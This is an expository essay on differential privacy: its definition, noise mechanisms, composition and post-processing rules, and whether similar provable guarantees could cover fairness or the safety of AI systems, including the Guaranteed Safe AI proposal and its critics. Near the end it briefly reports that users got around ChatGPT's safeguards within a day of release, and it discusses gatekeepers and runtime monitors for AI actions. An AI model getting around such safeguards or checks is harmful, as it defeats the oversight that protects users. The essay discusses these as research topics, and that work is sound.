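# Differential privacy as a template for other provable properties of AI systems

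## What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical definition of what it means for a computation on personal data to protect the people in the dataset. Roughly, it requires every possible output to be almost as likely whether or not any one person's record is included. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry and colleagues introduced the definition in 2006 in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*. In *Differential privacy from axioms*, Blanc, Pires and Pitassi (2025) call it the de facto notion of privacy in both theory and practice. Large technology companies and the US Census Bureau use it, according to NIST, the US standards agency. In March 2025, NIST issued final guidelines for evaluating vendors' claims about it.

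### Why removing names is not enough

Hospitals, census offices and streaming services hold records that researchers could learn a great deal from. Deleting the names before sharing these records is not enough to protect people's privacy, because the remaining fields often identify a person just as well. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (de Medeiros, Naveed and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that birth date, gender and postal code together single out 87% of the US population. Anyone with a second dataset that contains both those fields and names can match the two and put names to the records. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes two well-known cases. In one, voter registration lists were enough to identify the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts. In the other, researchers matched "anonymized" Netflix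 viewing histories with public reviews on the Internet Movie Database.

Publishing only totals does not solve the problem either. Suppose an attacker knows that Mr. X is in a medical database, and asks how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, then how many people not named X have it. Both questions concern large groups, but the difference between the answers reveals whether Mr. X has the trait. The database's owner could refuse such pairs of questions, but a refusal can itself reveal information, and Dwork and Roth point out that there may be no procedure for recognizing the dangerous pairs if the query language is rich enough. Genetic studies used to publish how common each of many thousands of variants was among patients with a disease. After researchers found that someone who had a person's genome could in theory use those averages to work out whether that person was among the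 patients, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust closed public access to the figures.

A machine-learning model is also a summary of its training data, and it is vulnerable to a similar attack called membership inference, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular person's data were included.

Dwork (2011), in *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, argues that the famous privacy failures came from inadequate goals rather than faulty implementations. Those goals took no account of what an attacker might know from other sources. A better goal must protect privacy whatever else the attacker knows.

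### The definition

Let M be a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and produces an output. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

Changing one person's record can raise the probability of any event by at most a factor of e^ε (epsilon), plus a small allowance δ (delta). The 2006 paper had only ε; a second paper that year added δ. Since x and x′ can swap places, the bound works in both directions, and when δ is zero the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, and 148 at ε = 5, where the guarantee is weak.

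Neighbouring datasets differ in one person's record. Some authors mean that one dataset has an extra row, and others that both have the same number of rows but the contents of one row differ. Dwork (2022), in *Differential privacy*, remarks that the choice rarely makes more than a factor of two difference. For example, in a table of counts by age group, adding a person changes one count, while replacing a person can lower one count and raise another.

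The algorithm has to be randomized. A deterministic algorithm gives each output a probability of either 0 or 1, so if two neighbouring datasets led to different outputs, the inequality would require δ to be at least 1. A deterministic algorithm therefore satisfies the definition only if it gives the same output for every dataset.

The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbours, including datasets that nobody will ever collect and people whose records are extreme. A guarantee that held only on average over typical datasets would be easier to satisfy, but it could expose outliers, who may have the most to lose. The inequality must also hold for every set S, so nobody has to list the possible harms in advance. S can represent a minor event, such as "the published count is above 400", or a serious one, such as "an insurer who reads the output turns Mary down".

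The probabilities come only from the random choices inside M. The two datasets are fixed, and the definition does not depend on how the data arose or what the attacker knows. Even an attacker who has every record but one learns little about the remaining record from the output. However, correlations between records, such as those within a family, complicate what this guarantee implies.

Researchers call two output distributions that are close in this sense indistinguishable, and the property was originally named "ε-indistinguishability". If δ is zero, a test that uses an output to guess whether the dataset was x or x′, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, can correctly detect x′ at most e^ε times as often, or about 5.5% of the time at ε = 0.1. *Differential Privacy and its Application to Survey Data* (Charest and Drechsler, 2026) describes the result as plausible deniability, meaning that a person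 can claim their record had any value, and no one can refute the claim from the output.

Even a small δ can allow serious breaches of privacy. An algorithm that publishes the entire dataset with probability one in a million, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.000001, as Dwork observes, but few people would want to use it. Another algorithm publishes each row in full with probability δ. With a million rows and δ at one in a thousand, it exposes about a thousand people each time it runs. For this reason δ should be far smaller than one divided by the number of people. Analysts accept a nonzero δ largely because it lets them use noise from the Gaussian distribution (the bell curve). The ratio between two bell curves with slightly different centres grows without limit far out in the tails, so no finite ε covers every output, and δ has to account for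 the rare extreme ones.

### Randomized response

The oldest differentially private procedure predates the definition of differential privacy by four decades. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed it in 1965 for surveys about embarrassing or illegal behaviour.

Suppose an interviewer asks a respondent whether she has ever evaded tax. She flips a coin where the interviewer cannot see it. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore gives the true answer with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Someone who has evaded tax says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who has not says "yes" with probability 1/4. These probabilities differ by a factor of 3, as do those for "no", so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0.

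If an interviewer thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the respondent had evaded tax, hearing "yes" should raise that to 25%, a real increase but far from proof.

The survey can still estimate how many respondents have evaded tax. If 200 of 1,000 have, the expected number of "yes" answers is 350, with 150 from them and 200 from the other 800. An analyst who knows the procedure can subtract the 250 "yes" answers expected if nobody had evaded tax and double the remainder, which gives 200. The coin flips add an error to this estimate with a standard deviation of about 27 people.

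Whether 1.1 is a good value for ε is partly a matter of judgment. Theorists often recommend an ε of about 1, according to *Randomized Response Surveys*, a guide from the open-source software project OpenDP. Charest and Drechsler find little consensus on what is acceptable in practice, and Dwork calls the choice of ε a social question.

### A count with Laplace noise

In randomized response, only the respondent sees the true answer, but this requires a lot of noise. A hospital that already holds the true records can add noise once, to the total. The amount of noise it needs depends on the sensitivity of the quantity it publishes, which is the most that quantity can change between neighbouring datasets. A count has a sensitivity of 1 because one person can change it by at most 1.

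The standard noise comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. Its density at y is (1/2λ) · e^(−|y|/λ), where λ is the scale. The rule is to set the scale to the sensitivity divided by ε:

λ = sensitivity / ε.

To prove the guarantee for a count, let f(x) and f(x′) be the true counts on two neighbouring datasets x and x′, and let the noise scale be λ = 1/ε. The two counts differ by at most 1. For the hospital to publish the number t, the noise must equal t − f(x) if the dataset is x and t − f(x′) if it is x′. These two values are at most 1 apart, so the heights of the Laplace curve at them differ by a factor of at most e^(1/λ) = e^ε. This bound holds for every t, so it also holds for the probability of any set of outputs.

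If ε is 0.1, the scale is 10 and the standard deviation is √2 times that, about 14. A hospital with 412 patients who carry the sickle cell trait might publish 405 or 421. That is good enough for most purposes, and the same noise would serve equally well if the count were 41,200, because the size of the dataset does not enter the formula. The attack on Mr. X now fails. The difference between the two noisy answers has a standard deviation of 20, while his own status moves it by 1. (The two answers together do use up twice the ε of one, by the rule for composition.)

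At the tax survey's ε of ln 3, Laplace noise on a count has a standard deviation of about 1.3, compared with 27 for randomized response with 1,000 people. The gap grows roughly as the square root of the number of people, as Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2016) show in the journal version of the original paper. With Laplace noise, though, respondents have to trust whoever holds the data.

The average of n salaries has a sensitivity equal to the range of possible salaries divided by n. If there is no upper limit on a salary, one person can move the average by any amount, so the sensitivity is infinite and no amount of Laplace noise is enough. The usual remedy is to impose a limit, for example by treating every salary above some ceiling as equal to the ceiling.

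### Groups of people

The definition covers one record, but a weaker guarantee for several follows at once. If x and x′ differ in k records, change them one at a time, passing through datasets x₀ = x, x₁, …, x_k = x′. With δ = 0, each step costs a factor of e^ε:

Pr[M(x₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x₁) ∈ S] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) · Pr[M(x_k) ∈ S].

A group of k people gets the same kind of guarantee with ε multiplied by k, a property called group privacy. With ε = 0.1, a family of five's data can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^0.5, about 1.6. For a hundred people the limit is e^10, about 22,000, which is too large to offer meaningful protection.

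The guarantee must eventually become empty as the group it covers grows. Dwork and colleagues use the same chain of one-person replacements to explain why ε cannot be as small as the corresponding quantities in cryptography. If ε were much smaller than 1/n for a dataset of n people, replacing everybody in it would barely change the output distribution, so the output would carry almost no information about the dataset.

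### What the definition leaves unprotected

Differential privacy limits only the harm that comes from taking part in a dataset. Dwork illustrates this with a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. Mary smokes, her insurer knows it, and her premiums go up. The finding harmed Mary, but taking part didn't, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without her. If the chance of a result that raises her premiums is 50% without her data, then at ε = 0.1 it is at most about 55% with her data.

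In an everyday sense, Mary has lost some privacy, because the insurer knows more about her health than before. But a definition that ruled out such inferences would rule out the study, whose purpose was to learn something about smokers, and Mary may also use the finding to quit. Differential privacy instead compares the actual world with one in which the same analysis ran without her data.

The definition also doesn't require an algorithm to be useful. An algorithm that prints the same word for every dataset satisfies it perfectly, with ε and δ both zero. Finding an algorithm that satisfies the definition and is also accurate takes further work.

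### From statistics to trained models

In machine learning, the algorithm M is the whole training run, and its output is the trained model. Neighbouring inputs are training sets that differ in one example, and the promise is that training would have been almost as likely to produce a model with any given behaviour had that example been absent. The dominant method is a private version of stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for training neural networks. The ordinary version repeatedly takes a small batch of examples, computes a gradient for each (the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its error on that example), and moves the parameters accordingly. One strange example can have an enormous gradient, so the sensitivity of a step is unbounded, as with the salaries. The private version therefore clips the gradients, shrinking any that exceed a fixed maximum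 length to that length, then sums them and adds Gaussian noise proportional to the maximum. Each step then satisfies the definition, composition bounds the total privacy loss over what may be tens of thousands of steps, and by post-processing invariance no later use of the finished model can weaken the guarantee. The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If one person wrote forty of the training examples, a guarantee for single examples gives that person only the group version, with k = 40.

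The inequality requires only a randomized algorithm, a choice of which inputs count as neighbours, and a limit on how far the output distribution may move between them, so it can be applied to properties other than privacy. The neighbours could be two images that differ in a few pixels, or two training sets of which only one contains a certain novel. People want AI systems to have many properties that no one can yet prove, including honesty and a willingness to accept correction. The question is which of these properties can be defined in the same form, and whether the definitions would still be useful.

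## Composition, post-processing and the other properties that made it usable

A system that handles personal data may use the same records thousands of times. Training a neural network uses them at every step, and a census bureau publishes many tables from one set of forms. Engineers prove privacy guarantees for small parts of such a system, such as a noisy count, because proving one for the whole system at once would be impractical. They then extend the guarantees to the whole with two rules. Post-processing invariance means that any further computation using only a private output preserves its guarantee, and composition gives a guarantee for several outputs used together. Dwork attributes the success of differential privacy mainly to composition, which makes it "programmable".

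### Post-processing

Suppose M is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and a function f with no access to the data turns M's output into something else. It might round a count, draw a chart or use a trained model to answer a question. For any set T of final results, let S be the set of outputs of M that f sends into T. Then f(M(x)) lies in T exactly when M(x) lies in S, so

Pr[f(M(x)) ∈ T] = Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ = e^ε · Pr[f(M(x′)) ∈ T] + δ.

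If f is randomized, the inequality holds for each outcome of its random choices. Those choices do not depend on the data, so the inequality also holds on average.

The proof is short because the definition covers every set S. If the definition covered only a list of recognized harms, f could produce a harm whose set S was not on the list.

An attacker is also a function f. The proof puts no limit on computing power or on the other datasets an attacker might consult, and it also applies to attacks that nobody has invented yet. By contrast, Cyffers (2025) points out in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* that a privacy measure based on currently known attacks is unlikely to stay valid as machine learning develops. The property also saves designers work, because they can add noise at the one point where the data enter a system and ignore privacy in everything downstream. Private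 training of neural networks and many methods for generating synthetic data work this way.

### Composition

Suppose two algorithms are differentially private with parameters ε₁ and ε₂, both with δ = 0, and run on the same dataset with independent randomness. The probability of a particular pair of outputs is the product of their separate probabilities. Changing one person's record changes the first probability by a factor of at most e^ε₁ and the second by at most e^ε₂, so it changes the product by at most e^(ε₁+ε₂). The epsilons therefore add, and the same argument works for any number of algorithms. When δ is not zero, the deltas add too.

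The analyst may choose M₂ after seeing what M₁ produced. A health official who sees a surprisingly high count of some disease can then ask for counts by district. The proof hardly changes, because the second algorithm still satisfies the definition with ε₂ whatever the first output was, so its factor is still at most e^ε₂. This feature, called adaptivity, is essential for training neural networks because each gradient depends on parameters that earlier noisy steps produced.

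*Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024) describes adaptive composition as a game. Someone secretly sets a bit b to 0 or 1 before the first round. In each of k rounds, an adversary who has seen all earlier outputs picks two neighbouring datasets and a private algorithm. The adversary then receives the algorithm's output on the first dataset if b is 0, or on the second if b is 1. A composition theorem limits how well the adversary can tell whether b is 0 or 1. Because the datasets can change from round to round, the theorem also covers a person whose records are in several databases with different owners.

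Adding up the ε of each step gives a weak guarantee over many steps. A hundred steps at ε = 0.1 add up to 10, which allows the probabilities under x and x′ to differ by a factor of about 22,000. That figure is usually far too pessimistic. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under x to its probability under x′. The loss is positive when the output is more likely under x and negative when it is more likely under x′, and with δ = 0 it always lies between −ε and ε. The total reaches 10 only if all 100 outputs are more likely under x by the largest factor the definition allows. In practice many of the losses cancel. For small ε the average loss per step is at most ε², or 0.01 here, so the total over 100 steps averages at most 1, with random variation around it.

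The advanced composition theorem, which Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010, makes use of this cancellation. For k steps, each (ε, δ)-differentially private, and any small δ′ that the analyst chooses, the whole sequence is (ε′, kδ + δ′)-differentially private with

ε′ = ε · √(2k · ln(1/δ′)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

The first term allows for random variation and the second for the average drift. With k = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ′ = 10⁻⁶, the first is 5.26 and the second 1.05, for a total of about 6.3 instead of 10.

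An ε of 6.3 is still weak, since it allows a factor of about 550. Designers more often start with a limit on the total and calculate the ε allowed per step. If the total for 100 steps must not exceed 1, addition allows an ε of 0.01 per step and the advanced theorem allows about 0.018, which cuts the noise nearly in half. The advantage grows with the number of steps, because the first term of the advanced bound grows only as the square root of k. For ten thousand steps at ε = 0.01, addition gives a total of 100 and the advanced bound gives about 6.3. Addition gives the smaller total for short sequences, up to about 34 steps at ε = 0.1.

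The saving depends on δ′. Suppose a respondent answers the tax question from the previous section k times, with fresh coip flips each time. Someone who has evaded tax says "yes" every time with probability (3/4)^k, and someone who has not does so with probability (1/4)^k. The ratio is 3^k, which matches the bound given by adding the ε values, so no theorem can improve on that bound when δ = 0. But unbroken runs of "yes" are very rare when k is large, and a small δ′ is enough to cover them.

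Later work tightened the bound. Dwork reports that the second term can be halved, which brings the example down to about 5.8, and *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) gives the exact answer for steps with equal parameters. When the parameters differ, computing it is intractable in general. Other researchers changed the definition. Rényi differential privacy and related definitions limit the distribution of the privacy loss rather than only its extremes, and their parameters add, so no square-root formula is needed. The Census Bureau used one of these definitions for the 2020 census.

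Greater precision can make composition harder. A newer definition, f-differential privacy, describes the full trade-off between false alarms and missed detections for anyone trying to tell x from x′. It can describe the risk more accurately than a single ε and δ. But Fernandes, McIver and Sadeghi (2025) write in *Composition Theorems for f-Differential Privacy* that the lack of simple composition laws has made it hard to use beyond a few specific mechanisms, and they set out to supply such laws.

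### A budget for privacy

Designers can treat ε as a budget because it is a number that adds up under composition. They couldn't do this with a definition that algorithms only pass or fail. *Composition of Differential Privacy* (2022) compares ε to money that a designer divides among the parts of a system, where a larger share makes one part more accurate and leaves less for the others. Suppose a hospital allows a total ε of 1 for ten counts. An equal split gives each count 0.1 and noise with a standard deviation of about 14. If one count matters most, the hospital can give it 0.5 and divide the rest equally among the other nine. The noise then falls to about 3 for that count and rises to about 25 for each of the others. Once the hospital has used the whole budget, it stops answering questions about those records.

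This kind of budgeting requires the analyst to fix ε before seeing any results. Often the analyst instead knows how accurate the answer must be and wants to use the smallest ε that achieves that accuracy. In 2017 Katrina Ligett and colleagues proposed a definition for this situation, called ex-post privacy, in which the algorithm's final ε may depend on the data.

Räisä, Koskela and Honkela (2026), in *Accuracy-First Rényi Differential Privacy and Post-Processing Immunity*, examined whether such definitions still hold after post-processing, which earlier work had neglected. They proved that the 2017 definition does, at least for algorithms with discrete or continuous outputs. A relaxation from 2022 does not, although it sounds almost the same as the ordinary (ε, δ) definition. It lets the privacy loss exceed the stated ε with probability at most δ.

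The difference shows up in a small example. Let the permitted factor e^ε be 2 and let δ be 0.01, and consider an algorithm with three possible outputs:

| Output | Probability under x | Probability under x′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.01 | 0 |
| b | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| c | 0.59 | 0.80 |

Only output a breaks the factor-of-2 limit, and it occurs with probability 0.01, so the algorithm satisfies the relaxed definition. If someone then replaces both a and b with a single symbol, that symbol has probability 0.41 under x and 0.20 under x′. The ratio is slightly above 2, so outputs that break the limit now occur 41% of the time. The algorithm fails the relaxed definition after a step that only discarded information. The ordinary definition avoids this problem because it adds δ to the limit on the probability of a whole set of outputs, and 0.41 is no more than 2 × 0.20 + 0.01.

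Researchers do not yet know whether a third version of ex-post privacy, closer to the ordinary (ε, δ) definition, still holds after post-processing. Räisä and colleagues developed a fourth version, based on Rényi differential privacy, and proved that it holds after post-processing and composes adaptively. They tested it by generating synthetic census-style data, raising ε through seven values from 0.01 to 1 until a classifier trained on the data was accurate enough.

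### Two anonymized tables that identify a patient

Older methods of anonymization had no composition rule. The best known, k-anonymity, requires every record in a published table to match at least k − 1 others in all the fields that might identify someone. Publishers do this by making those fields coarser, for instance by replacing ages with ranges and cutting digits off postal codes. The sensitive field, such as a diagnosis, stays exact.

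*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) describes two hypothetical hospitals in the same city that each publish a k-anonymous table of patient records. Alice's employer knows her age, 28, her postal code and that she recently visited both hospitals. In the first table, which is 4-anonymous, four records match her, with diagnoses of AIDS, heart disease and two viral infections. In the second, which is 6-anonymous, six records match her, with diagnoses of AIDS, flu, two cases of tuberculosis and two of cancer. Only AIDS appears in both groups, so the employer learns Alice's diagnosis. Each table satisfies its own definition, but there is no rule for combining a k of 4 with a k of 6 into a guarantee that covers both tables.

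The attack works whenever a scheme publishes exact sensitive values and lets an attacker find the group to which a person belongs. Ganta and colleagues ran it on two census databases and found that k-anonymity and two refinements, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness, were vulnerable. The schemes were not designed for independent releases about the same people, so Ganta and colleagues did not call this a flaw in them. But a hospital seldom knows what other organizations will publish. Some researchers had tried to account for outside knowledge by assuming a limit on how complex the attacker's information could be. A second hospital's table exceeds any such limit, because the table's complexity grows with the size of the dataset.

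If both hospitals had instead published differentially private statistics with ε = 0.1, Alice's total privacy loss would be at most 0.2, and neither hospital would need to know that the other existed. This works because the guarantee holds whatever an attacker knows, including the other hospital's release. A guarantee that assumed a particular distribution of the data could fail after the first release, since each release changes what an attacker should believe about the data. Pufferfish, a framework that uses assumed distributions, does not compose in general.

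### Fair parts in an unfair system

A property defined in the same form as differential privacy does not necessarily compose. In 2012 Dwork and four colleagues proposed individual fairness, which requires an algorithm to treat similar people similarly. For each task, such as deciding who sees a job advertisement, a metric D assigns every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1. A randomized classifier is fair if, for every pair u and v, the distributions of their outcomes differ by at most D(u, v). If the outcome is yes or no, their chances of a "yes" differ by at most D(u, v). The pair of people takes the place of the two neighbouring datasets in differential privacy.

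*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that fair classifiers can combine into an unfair system. Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, so their distance for that task is 0, and the employer bids to show each of them its advertisement with probability 0.8. A seller of household goods bids for the first woman with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.2, which is fair under the metric for household goods because the first has just moved house. The website has one slot, and the seller wins it whenever both bid. The first woman then sees the job advertisement with probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 and the second with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two tasks with nontrivial metrics, and any rule for settling ties, some pair of fair classifiers is unfair when combined. They also cite field studies in which advertisements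 intended to be gender-neutral reached men and women unequally because other advertisers competed for women's attention.

Failures also occur within a single task. Suppose two college applicants are at a distance of 0.1, and each of two colleges independently admits the first with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.3. Each college is fair, because its two probabilities differ by no more than the distance. But the applicants' chances of getting into at least one college are 0.36 and 0.51, a difference of 0.15.

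In this second example the combined difference of 0.15 is less than the sum of the separate differences, 0.1 + 0.1. But individual fairness has no parameter that may grow, so the combined system must meet the same limit, set by the metric, as each college. The advertisements fail because each fairness task has its own metric, whereas every analysis in differential privacy uses the same relation of neighbouring datasets. A difference between the two women that is legitimate for household goods therefore affects a task in which they count as identical.

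Dwork and Ilvento propose fixing the advertising case by first choosing an advertiser at random, then letting only that advertiser decide. With a fair coin, each woman sees the job advertisement with probability 0.4. But the website shows fewer advertisements, and someone has to control the whole system. The fix also means that nobody can establish fairness by testing the classifiers one at a time.

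### Whether a weaker definition could compose as well

Worst-case protection can require a lot of noise, so researchers have looked for weaker definitions that protect only typical datasets. Blanc and colleagues showed that, under certain conditions, any such definition that keeps the advantages of composition would offer little that differential privacy does not.

They consider any measure that gives each algorithm a privacy cost of zero or more, and call an algorithm private if its cost is at most 1. They then impose four axioms, the first of which has two parts. For each, they also found a measure that satisfies everything else and approves of something absurd:

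| Axiom | Requirement | What could count as private without it |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing, part 1 | Reordering the rows before running an algorithm does not raise its cost | Publishing the first half of the dataset |
| Preprocessing, part 2 | Replacing record values according to a fixed rule does not raise the cost | Publishing the whole dataset whenever one value fills at least 60% of it |
| No blatant non-privacy | No attacker can recover 90% of the dataset from a private algorithm's output | Every algorithm |
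| Strong composition | Running ℓ algorithms of cost ε costs about ε · ℓ^c, for some c below 1 | Publishing the first half of the dataset |
| Linear scalability | Given k times as much data, some equally capable algorithm has a cost of about 1/k | Publishing the first half of the dataset |

The third requirement applies to data so varied that an attacker could not have guessed any record beforehand. Strong composition does not have to be adaptive, and post-processing invariance is not an axiom.

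Blanc and colleagues prove that for any algorithm that is private by such a measure, there is an (ε, δ)-differentially private algorithm that solves the same statistical tasks, with a failure rate at most a constant factor higher. It needs more data, but the amount grows only polynomially in the original sample size n, 1/ε and log(1/δ). They also prove the converse, that differential privacy satisfies the axioms once ε and δ are combined into one number.

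The proof begins with an unstable algorithm, one whose output distribution tends to differ noticeably between two datasets drawn from the same population. If the algorithm is run repeatedly on one dataset, with the record values scrambled differently each time, each run gives an attacker who knows the scramblings a little information about which dataset went in. About n log n runs reveal nearly all of it, so together they are blatantly non-private. By the preprocessing axiom, each run has no more privacy loss than the original algorithm. If that loss were below roughly n^(−c), the runs together would count as private by strong composition, which is a contradiction. Any algorithm with a loss that low must therefore be stable, and an existing technique converts stable algorithms into differentially private ones.

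An algorithm that is merely private may have a privacy loss as high as 1, but linear scalability lets us reduce that loss by adding data. If we increase the number of records from n to kn, the loss falls to about 1/k, while the threshold falls to about (kn)^(−c). If c is 1/2, the best exponent known, the loss drops below the threshold once k exceeds about n, so the new dataset has about n² records. If c were 1, the loss would have to fall below 1/(kn), which is smaller than 1/k for any amount of data. The argument therefore works only if the total privacy loss under composition grows more slowly than the sum of the individual losses.

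In *Composition for Pufferfish Privacy*, Bai, He and colleagues (2026) object that the result applies only to independent records. It does not cover a medical dataset in which one person's infection may show up in the records of relatives. They also call the axioms restrictive. Definitions that limit what an attacker may come to believe almost always violate the preprocessing axiom. Even differential privacy with δ = 0 violates strong composition, because the best bound on the combined epsilon is the sum of the individual epsilons. Since setting δ to zero makes the guarantee stricter, failing the axioms does not show that a definition protects too little. Blanc and colleagues acknowledge the δ = 0 case and leave open which axioms would describe it.

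After the conversion, a study with 1,000 participants might need about a million to get the same result with differential privacy, and the replacement algorithm may take too long to run. A weaker definition could therefore still be worthwhile where data are scarce. The theorem is even less useful for properties other than privacy, because one of its axioms is specifically about exposing a dataset. Anyone who adapts the definition to another purpose has to prove composition and post-processing again.

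## A guarantee about the training algorithm, and how it is audited

Differential privacy is a property of the procedure that trains a model, not of the finished model. The definition compares two distributions of outputs, and a finished model is only one output, so a company that advertises a "differentially private model" is speaking loosely. Proofs about AI systems can concern quite different things, and the evidence a proof needs depends on what it concerns.

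Some claims, such as differential privacy, are about a training algorithm, and proving them requires the code and a good source of random numbers. Other claims are about a single trained model, for instance that an image classifier gives the same label to every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph (randomized smoothing provides certificates of this sort). Proving these requires the model's parameters. The most ambitious claims are about what a model does in the world, for instance that an AI system controlling a power grid will not cause a blackout. Proving that also requires a description of the grid, the weather and the customers.

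### Why a model alone cannot show a violation

Most program verification concerns single runs. If a program must never divide by zero, one run in which it does so is enough to prove a violation. *Proving differential privacy in Hoare logic* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) points out that many security properties relate several runs. Computer scientists call these hyperproperties, and the ones that relate two runs are 2-safety properties. Suppose the response time of a login program must not depend on the stored password. A single run that takes 40 milliseconds can't show a violation, but a second run that takes 60 milliseconds, with a different stored password and everything else the same, does.

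Differential privacy is a probabilistic 2-safety property because it compares runs on neighbouring datasets. One run on each dataset is not enough to expose a violation, because each run is just one draw from its distribution.

Two extreme cases test whether this is the right way to think about privacy. In the first, an algorithm ignores its dataset and prints nine random digits. It is perfectly private, with ε and δ both zero. If the dataset holds the Social Security numbers of a million people, about one run in a thousand will print one of them. Nobody can learn anything from the match, even though it looks like a serious leak, because the same digits were just as likely without that person's record.

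A language model trained with differential privacy could produce a sentence that happens to match a patient's file. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, a reader who initially saw a 50% chance that the patient was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most 73%. The sentence might still embarrass the patient, but differential privacy doesn't cover that harm because staying out of the dataset would have done little to prevent it.

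In the second case, a company owns two harmless spam filters, A and B, which it built years ago from public data. Its new "training algorithm" releases A if Alice's record is in the dataset and B if it is not. Neither filter contains anything about Alice, but anyone who knows the rule can tell from the release whether she was in the data. No finite ε and no δ below 1 can accommodate this. Now suppose a competitor with the same two filters chooses between them by tossing a coin, which is perfectly private. The two companies may publish identical files, so no inspection of a file, however thorough, can tell which company protected Alice. (For the same reason, nobody can read off a model whether it has truly "unlearned" a record.)

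If a model recites a long and unusual passage from its training data, that is still good evidence against a privacy claim. But this evidence depends on knowing, from outside the model, that training without the passage would almost never have produced a model that recites it.

### What this buys and what it costs

The great advantage of a guarantee about the training algorithm is that nobody has to understand the network to prove it. The privacy proof for training with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise uses the clipping length, the amount of noise, the fraction of the data in each batch and the number of steps. It does not depend on what the network computes, and it is the same for ten thousand parameters as for a hundred billion. Proofs about a trained network do have to account for what it computes. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains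 a widely used software-testing library, calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", since even a small model of a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can handle.

Nothing in the model file shows whether the guarantee holds, so the recipient must trust the developer, inspect the training process or repeat it. Even a small departure from the training algorithm can affect the guarantee. For example, a developer who trains ten private models and releases the one that scores best on the private data has run a different algorithm, and must account for the privacy loss from all ten training runs and from the selection.

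Guarantees about the training algorithm have a further limitation for properties other than privacy. A proof that a training method produces a dangerous model in at most one run in a million would be reassuring before training, but the owner of a dangerous model could not tell from it that theirs was dangerous. This problem is less serious for privacy because the harm covered lies in the link between a record and the output, which is a property of the procedure, whereas danger is a property of the particular model in use.

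### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for proofs about what AI systems do in the world. It argues that testing is inadequate for the most dangerous systems because testers can miss serious failures. Users found ways around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of prior evaluation.

Their alternative has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct, or at least a bound on the probability that it fails. The world model is necessary because most of the harms people want to prevent depend on what happens outside the system. A proof about inputs and outputs alone might establish that a chatbot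 never prints a certain word, but whether its advice hurts someone depends on who follows it and how. As with differential privacy, the guarantee doesn't require understanding how the network works internally. In one version of the idea, the AI system must submit a proof with each action it proposes, and a simple gatekeeper checks the proof before allowing the action.

Critics concentrate on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while physics, chemistry and biology do not come with complete sets of symbolic rules. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to guarantee that bugs would not make the onboard software fail, but they proved nothing about the landing as a whole. By one analysis, software accounts for only about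 20% of the risk on Mars missions. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the three components only move the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world.

In *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, Nora Ammann, one of the proposal's co-authors, argues that a model can be vague and still be right. If a model includes only the claim that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, and the claim is true, a safety proof that relies on nothing more precise will hold. Ammann also disputes Dickson's argument that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body. To show that a virus cannot infect people, Ammann argues, it would be enough to check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells. Engineers could also monitor a running system and switch to a cautious backup when observations depart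 from the model. Ammann concedes that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain, and recommends it for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains.

One critic, who had attended the workshop where the proposal took shape, commented on Ammann's post, dismissing the idea that anyone could build models that are both reliably true and precise enough to be useful. The critic added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The second objection seems unfair, since the guarantee is conditional on the world model and monitoring tests that condition. But even a small chance of error in the world model can greatly weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the world model has a probability of at most p of being wrong at each step, a system that is proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least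 (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to 37% after a thousand steps.

This dispute does not apply to differential privacy, which needs no world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they would provide, and they give the highest rank to using no world model and requiring the specification to hold in every possible world. Differential privacy comes close to that, since its inequality covers every dataset and every attacker. It can be this general because it only has to cover the process up to the model's release. Anything done with the model afterwards is post-processing, which cannot weaken the guarantee. A claim about blackouts would have to cover what happens after release, so the success of differential privacy is little evidence about whether proofs of that kind are feasible.

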